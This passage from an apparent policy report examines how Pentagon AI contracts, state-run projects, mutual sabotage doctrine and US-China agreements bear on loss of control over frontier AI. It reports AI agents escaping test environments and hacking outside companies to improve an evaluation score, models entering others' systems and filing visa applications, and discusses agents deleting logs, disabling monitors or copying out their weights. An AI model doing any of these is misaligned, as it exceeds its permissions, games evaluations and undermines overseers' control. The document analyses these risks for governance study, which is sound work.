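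Developers may also be unable to monitor how their models behave in classified settings. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version of Claude without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. Independent testing is valuable because a company should not be the only judge of its own product. But the people who know most about a model's failures also need to hear when it behaves strangely, especially if the behaviour appears only in conditions they cannot reproduce. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions about an operation as one reason for the designation, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask such questions.

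The government's lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The lawyers and Rao were worried about behaviour that a company might build into a model on purpose. But if testers cannot rule out a deliberately hidden restriction, they also cannot rule out a harmful tendency that arose in training without anyone's knowledge.

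Other companies' models have the same problem. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, so replacing it with ChatGPT and Grok did not make the Pentagon's AI easier to inspect. Using several suppliers lets staff compare one model's answers with another's and switch more quickly when one fails. But it also gives the Pentagon more models to test, and models trained in similar ways may share hidden faults.

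## How military buying and state control affect safety work

A government that buys frontier models influences how their developers divide money and staff, including how much goes to safety. Developers do four main kinds of safety work. Alignment researchers look for ways to train models to pursue the goals people intend, and to detect when models don't. Testing measures what a model can do and how it behaves, mostly before release. Monitoring means watching for misbehaviour once people are using the model. Security against theft mainly protects the model's weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

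### What a military customer wants

Armed forces have the strongest reason to pay for security, since an enemy that stole a model's weights would have the same model at almost no cost. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 (copy posted by Chiang) has a heading on building high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of protection. They doubted that companies could reach the highest level, which is meant to stop the most capable states, without help from national security agencies. Some of these measures also guard against loss of control. For example, a strict limit on how much data can leave a data centre makes it harder for either a spy or the model itself to copy the weights out.

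A military customer will also pay for testing, but mainly to find out whether the model does the job. It is unclear whether the Pentagon tested for anything else before it chose four companies as suppliers in July 2025. DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Pentagon had vetted the companies' models for safety before awarding the contracts, and an official replied with a general statement about their purpose.

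Another part of the government, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested frontier models for dangerous abilities since 2024. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in May Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the center access to models before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed. Testers can then see what the underlying model can do, and therefore what abilities someone who stole it would get.

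Armed forces also want to monitor AI use, but they want to do it themselves. A spy could learn what an army was planning from a log of its prompts, so a military customer has good reason to keep that log from the supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

Military customers have the least reason to pay for alignment research, because its benefits go to everyone who uses the model and few of them show up in a field trial. Military work can also draw staff away from alignment research, because each custom version of a model needs its own tests and engineers.

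### What the contracts contain

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The records cover the deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 and some later amendments. The government heavily redacted many of the pages.

The contracts cover more than software sales. The companies could receive test data for military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief officials on their newest models, join simulated exercises and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy.

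All four companies agreed to do a form of safety work, "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would warn the Pentagon about dangers from future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and would rather rely on independent assessment. But developers will usually know about a new ability first, so their forecasts are useful if somebody else checks them. Because the exercises deal with future models, they would not necessarily reveal that a model already in service had begun to behave strangely.

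An amended OpenAI contract of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the armed forces, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. These engineers might be well placed to notice odd AI behaviour, though secrecy rules could prevent them from telling colleagues who could fix it. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the records for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

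### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One version of the OpenAI contract, labelled P00003, lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables. It defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests the models should rarely refuse.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed a separate document on 6 February accepting the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that this version was not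 the final text. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

The records are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses, but they do not establish whether it received one. If OpenAI's account is right, the episode shows that a supplier could turn down a safety-related demand and still win the contract. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.

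### Fewer refusals and weaker control

A model that rarely refuses orders can still be easy to control. A spreadsheet, for example, never refuses a command, and it stays under its user's control. If a model refused every order from a general, including the order to shut down, the general could neither misuse nor control it.

Refusals mainly protect other people from the user, so reducing them mainly increases the risk of misuse. Armed forces have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. A commercial model may decline to discuss air strikes at all, which makes it useless to a targeting officer. Small refusal rates also add up over long tasks. If a model wrongly refuses 1 percent of steps, a 50-step task has about a 61 percent chance of running without interruption (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is about 95 percent.

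Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. This reading goes further than the wording, because monitoring, limited permissions and a separate network are also safeguards, and they work even on a model that never refuses a request.

Training a model to refuse less can nevertheless weaken control over it, because training that changes one behaviour may change others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now well behind the frontier, on 6,000 examples of writing insecure code without telling the user. About 20 percent of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were then harmful or hostile. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that developers could train a model for military tasks fairly safely if the training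 makes the legitimate purpose clear, but that training it simply to go along with harmful requests could change its behaviour much more widely.

Some refusals also directly help people keep control of an AI agent. A well-trained agent should refuse to delete its own logs, switch off a monitor or give itself new permissions. If developers reduce all kinds of refusals, the agent might do these things for a careless officer, an intruder on the network or another AI agent. Fewer interruptions would also make it easier for people to give the agent longer tasks, which could increase the reliance that leads to gradual loss of control.

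A contract could treat these cases differently by requiring an AI system to rarely refuse approved military tasks, to stop immediately when an authorised person orders it to, and to refuse any request to tamper with oversight. The definition in the disputed OpenAI document did not distinguish between them.

### How much leverage the Pentagon has

Military buying could favour compliant suppliers even if no company changed its views. The Pentagon would drop the companies that rejected its terms, and the others would gain revenue, experience and a say in what it bought next. The information-sharing clauses strengthen this effect, because only current suppliers can comment on the Pentagon's strategy.

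The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with companies that accepted its terms. PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* lists seven suppliers in a later round of deals: Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. But a company could accept all lawful uses and still take alignment seriously, even spending more than its rivals on safety research. The released records do not show any supplier cutting such research to win military work.

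The contracts are also small for most of these companies. The Pentagon's AI office capped each of the first four at $200 million (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's ran for two years, so it averaged at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, and Anthropic put its own at $14 billion in February 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google, took in about $400 billion in 2025. The exception is xAI, which expected revenue of only about $500 million in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that June.

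| Company | Yearly revenue, 2025 or early 2026 | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $400 billion | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | $20 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| xAI | $0.5 billion | 20% |

The Pentagon would have had to pay OpenAI $2 billion a year, more than its entire AI budget request for 2024, to provide a tenth of the company's revenue. The contract mattered far more to xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms with no reported exceptions. That fits the idea that a buyer has most influence over its weakest supplier, although xAI may have had no objection to the terms. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which earns much more from launching government satellites than from this contract.

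The Pentagon's influence over an AI company depends on how much its demands would cost the company. A contract worth $100 million a year is enough to persuade a company to pay for an audit or send regular incident reports, but not to slow down. With revenue of $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $1.7 billion a month, so a delay that cost it a tenth of that would wipe out more than a year of income from the contract. The contract is also too small to give OpenAI, by itself, much incentive to cut safety research that protects its main business.

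The government has much stronger leverage when it uses powers that an ordinary customer lacks. The supply-chain designation threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before their return. Losing its newest product is much harder for a company to ignore than losing a contract. The export controls pushed Anthropic toward more security, while the designation punished it for keeping two restrictions, so this kind of pressure can work for or against caution.

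### Whether armed forces raise standards

Those who welcome military buyers argue that armed forces care more about reliability than almost any other customer, because soldiers may die if a system behaves unpredictably. Armed forces also have test ranges, teams trained to act as the enemy, and long experience of rejecting equipment that fails. They can also protect secrets in ways a young company cannot.

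In the 2010s the US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for a rewrite of the software in an unmanned helicopter so that engineers could prove mathematically that key parts were free of certain flaws. Professional hackers given control of one part of the helicopter's computer could not take over the rest. Few commercial customers would have paid for such a rewrite. DARPA has since started AI Quantified, a program to find mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and SABER, which is meant to build a team that attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses.

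The Pentagon's AI office has also tested language models itself. In January 2025 it reported on a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and analysts tried out models for use in military medicine. They recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

The scale of this work is hard to judge because the Pentagon's budget has no single line for AI assurance, which means establishing that AI systems are safe and reliable enough to use. Recent staffing changes suggest that the Pentagon is doing less of it. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that independently checks how weapons perform in realistic conditions from 94 people to 46, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office for responsible use of AI was mostly unstaffed in early 2026. Staff numbers are an imperfect measure because the military services and suppliers also run tests, but an independent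 office is most valuable when everyone else involved wants a programme to go ahead.

The argument from reliability is therefore strongest for security and for frequent, visible faults, and it does not extend easily to hidden misalignment. Engineers could prove properties of the helicopter's critical software because it was small and people had written it line by line. Nobody can yet produce such proofs for a frontier model.

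### A single state-run project

A government that wanted more say over safety than it has as a customer could run frontier development itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would do this in some form by 2027 or 2028. He thought that start-ups could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies or be trusted with command of it, and he expected the leading companies' researchers to end up working in a secure government facility.

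No such project exists at the end of 2026. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research and leaves frontier models to the companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said in September 2026 that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

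Supporters of a single project expect it to end the domestic race. Formal models suggest that fewer competitors usually means less danger, and one director could use a lead to work on safety without worrying about another American company. But pooling resources would also speed up the project. If three equal companies merged, the new project would have three times the computing power of each, and its director could use that either to build a lead and then slow down or to reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

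Supporters of state control also expect it to improve security. OpenAI itself writes in a policy blueprint that only the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and deep expertise in weapons of mass destruction. But state secrecy has failed before. Klaus Fuchs passed designs from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and in 2017 attackers used hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency to spread WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Putting all the best models in one place would also give spies a single target.

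The most important argument for a state project is probably that it could pause AI development across the industry, since no company can stop its rivals. However, the government already has much of this power. Its export controls of June 2026 kept two finished models off the market without any change of ownership. Those controls restricted release rather than training, so the government would need further legal powers to halt the training of a dangerous model. It could acquire those powers without running the laboratories.

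Even a government that can pause its AI project may not do so. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany did not have one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason. The work continued even after Germany surrendered. An official running a national AI project to beat China would face similar pressure to finish.

The main objection to a classified project is that secrecy would end most public scrutiny. At present, independent groups such as METR can review a company's safety case and publish their disagreements, and employees can sign open letters. The project's managers would also tend to judge their own work, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did. From 1954 the commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, while also making nuclear weapons. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished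 it and created a separate regulator.

Rivals would probably notice if thousands of well-known researchers went silent and their employers merged, and might start their own projects in response. Inside the country, a few officials would control systems far more capable than anything available to the courts or the legislature. Misuse of that power could be as hard to reverse as a loss of control over AI.

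In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considered whether Western AGI projects should be merged into one. They thought a merger would reduce racing among Western companies but might intensify the race with China, and they were unsure how it would affect security. They tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power.

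A government could seemingly get much of the benefit of a state-run project with fewer drawbacks. It could set common rules on speed and security for several companies, give them protected facilities, and let security-cleared inspectors who do not answer to project managers examine their models. The companies could still find each other's mistakes. Both this arrangement and a state-run project would fail if the government itself put speed ahead of safety.

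### How far the government has gone

The Trump administration has moved partway towards directing frontier development, mostly through voluntary arrangements. A draft order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing it after the industry and his adviser David Sacks objected, and that the version signed in June allowed 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't let officials block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government nevertheless used export controls to hold back Anthropic's models in June. In August it discussed with the leading companies a framework for evaluating models, but Fortune found that it would not publish the document.

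On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had gone beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

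The two-page accord sets out four layers of controls and audits. In December the companies agreed on dates for them, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

| Layer | What each company should do | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
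| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems are fixed | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg presenting the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies may develop stronger models, and Gan's model suggests that audits alone would do little to slow a race.

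Of the four kinds of safety work, the accord mainly promotes testing and monitoring. This is still useful because the accord includes alignment among the things companies should monitor during training, when faults are easiest to correct. The value of the audits will depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or define the audit too narrowly to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

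On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told the companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). As of early December, no company had yet been required to complete an audit under the accord, so it is too early to say whether the audits will find anything or whether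 companies will act on the results.

The accord also fits poorly with military use. Amazon, Microsoft and Reflection supply AI to the Pentagon but have not signed the accord, while Anthropic signed it and is excluded from Pentagon contracts. An outside auditor would need a security clearance to examine a classified version of a model, and the dates agreed in December do not allow for that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic over use restrictions, is a vice chair of the task force and now helps oversee the safety commitments of companies that sell models to his own department.

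The Pentagon could use its purchases to make the commitments firmer. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules includes what the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to safety requirements. The institute warns that this gate and the blueprint's other main requirements have prerequisites. One is presumably an agreed audit standard, which the accord lacks. With such a standard, the Pentagon could refuse to buy any model without a completed audit, and complying would cost suppliers little compared with what the contracts pay.

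## Deterrence, agreements and verification between rival states

No higher body has authority over the United States and China, so they would have to restrain each other. Each can threaten to attack the other's most dangerous AI projects, or try to stay far enough ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. They can also agree on limits, if each can check that the other keeps to them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

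The best-known scheme based on threats is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate its rivals through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. The name recalls the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme.

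They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage. Developers might also lose control of it, because people would be supervising very little of the work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that either danger could give a rival a motive for sabotage. If the United States began a recursion, China might first corrupt a training run in secret, then openly attack data centres with malware, and finally fire missiles at them. American leaders who expected this escalation would have a strong reason not to begin.

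Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is both a forecast that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance and a recommendation that they make this arrangement more stable. The recommended measures include talks about which projects would provoke an attack, an agreed scale of increasingly severe responses, inspections, and data centres built far from cities. The forecast depends on whether rivals could detect a bid in advance, whether sabotage would work, and whether the fighting would stay limited.

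### Whether a rival would see the bid

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy to watch because the data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, and most laboratories protect their secrets poorly. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than American laboratories were spending, and senior American officials said it surprised them. A government that watches the wrong signs could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless cloud-computing project. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent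 who can see a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

The faster a secret recursion runs, the less likely a rival is to discover it in time. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence service has a 20 percent chance of discovering it each month. The chance of discovering it in time would be 93 percent if the recursion took a year (1 − 0.8¹²), 49 percent if it took three months, and 20 percent if it took one month. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, warns that a recursion might be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to.

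MIRI also doubts that there is a clear line to defend. Developers already use AI in their research and hand over a little more of it with each new model, so a rival may never find a moment that justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing. Nobody could mistake a national blackout for normal activity, so only the American response is uncertain, whereas two states might disagree about whether a recursion had even begun.

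Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections nobody can observe whether a state has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, so the threat gives little leverage. States could start with ordinary spying and add inspections later, but the arrangement would then be weakest at the beginning.

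### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage may delay a project without stopping it. A developer who discovers a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly.

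That may not be enough if the prize is very large. A state that cares only about its average return will go ahead if the prize, multiplied by its chance of success, exceeds the cost of the project. If world dominance is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to deter it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a related objection. A state loses its project whether it gives in to a threat or carries on until saboteurs wreck it, so it may as well try.

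Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less provocative methods. But a delay reduces the risk of losing control only if developers use the time for safety research. Developers who move a project into a bunker and keep out foreign spies will probably keep out independent testers as well.

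*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence through the threat of sabotage would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

### Whether the fighting would stay limited

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that rivals could deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American data centre would have to weigh the chance of American dominance in a few years against the chance of nuclear war within days. If American leaders expected China to hold back, the threat of sabotage would not deter them.

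Hendrycks and Khoja expect the early rungs of the escalation ladder to prevent this. Small, covert attacks would show that a state was serious while leaving time to negotiate, and remote data centres would limit deaths. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence, because a frightened nuclear power might attack a rival's project even without a doctrine.

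This is a fair reply to part of the criticism. But Hendrycks and Khoja also hope governments will come to accept sabotage of such projects as self-defence. That acceptance would make attacks based on wrong intelligence more likely. A government that expects an attack may also strike first. Both dangers grow when neither side can see clearly what the other is doing.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack hard enough to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's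 judgement, but even giving each step 80 percent would bring the total to only 51 percent.

MAIM also conflicts with other safety measures. It works only while AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, so Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would support it. A laboratory that Chinese intelligence can break into is also easier for criminals to break into, and looser limits on outgoing data would make it easier for a model to copy itself to outside computers.

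Researchers at RAND have proposed ways to reduce the temptation to attack without relying on sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. If a state believed it could survive a rival getting AGI first, it would have less reason to race or attack. Hardened power grids and networks might also limit the damage from an AI system that had escaped its developers.

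### Keeping a lead in order to be careful

A state that is far ahead of its rival, unlike one that is level, can stop to test its models and still finish first. People who want AI developers to be careful may therefore want the more careful side to have a large lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a version of this argument. According to Semafor, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and he supported controls on chip exports to China.

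The argument works only if the leading country uses its lead to make time for safety work. Each month of testing shrinks the lead, so there is always a reason to delay testing until the danger is more obvious or the lead is larger. A government may also value the lead for other reasons, such as defence, and a lead kept for defence cannot be given up for testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

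The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Fujimoto and Benz recount that its early nuclear policy focused on locking in this advantage, partly through a large increase in the stockpile. The stockpile grew from two bombs to about 170 in those years. The American lead made it possible to offer in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, but the United States proposed to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union did not trust the offer and refused it.

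Attempts to widen a lead also change what the follower does. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Chinese commentators argued that further American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent saw signs of this in November, when he described a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 as China built up its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. If so, export controls may preserve the American lead for some time. But if China eventually makes its own advanced chips, the United States will lose leverage and a fairly good way of estimating how much computing power China has.

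*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse. On this view, good risk management is itself a competitive advantage. The argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents, but a country that expects one early breakthrough to decide the competition will still put speed first.

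### The pacing proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for preparations, not for a slower pace now.

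A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. A company can therefore pause on its own for a while, but the employees want a way to pause for longer without giving the lead to whoever ignores the pause.

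Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes American legislation that would require laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

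The waiting period targets the recursion that MAIM is meant to deter, and it gives a rough measure of how much delay a lead allows. If the American lead is about four months, the recent average on Epoch AI's index, one wait would use up half to three-quarters of it, and two 60-day waits would use up all of it. This is the worst case, because a laboratory could do other work while it waited, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy. Still, repeated waits would need either a larger lead than the United States has now or some restraint from China.

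### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Washington summit in September 2026. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

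The channel is more relevant to loss of control than anything else the two governments have agreed on. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call could stop Chinese commanders from treating it as an American attack. The channel makes such a warning possible but does not require it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union went further and promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A similar promise for AI would need a shared definition of an incident, and experts do not yet agree on what counts as loss of control. Each government would also worry that a warning might reveal how advanced its models were and lead the other to speed up its own work.

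Within about a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced the voluntary White House accord with American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The rejection is compatible with the channel, which deals with incidents after they happen. Joint safety work could prevent some incidents, for example if the two countries shared methods for detecting when a model deceives its testers.

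The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This goes beyond a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the first commitment Bessent described is broader than the second, since most military decisions are not major actions. "Involved" could also describe an officer who approves a target every minute. If both armies took the new agreement seriously, it would slow the delegation of decisions to machines, but it would not address the risk of a civilian laboratory losing control of a model.

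### The UN decision and the Paris Call

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The rules would deal with weapons, so they would affect loss of control mainly by requiring people to supervise machines that can kill.

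The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security addresses the problem more directly but has fewer important signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web reported that they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

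| Measure | Who takes part | What they have committed to | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | United States and China | Setting up a line of communication | Direct, if they use it to report escapes |
| Statement on military decisions | United States and China | Human involvement, by Bessent's account | Limits delegation by armed forces |
| UN decision | Governments at the conference | Two years of drafting | Limited to weapons |
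| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Some outside testing and shared alerts | Direct, but without the two leading states |

None of these measures limits how capable a model may be or how fast anyone may develop it, but they may still be worth having. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which reduced risk through openness and contact instead of agreed arms reductions. The incident channel is one such measure.

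### What inspectors would have to measure

Limits on frontier AI development would need verification, and the methods that worked for missiles do not carry over easily. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Both sides could trust the result because it was a physical measurement against an agreed standard. No instrument can measure whether an AI model is dangerous. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

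Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and each chip can carry a serial number. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention location verification, which would show where a chip is but not who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing the chips.

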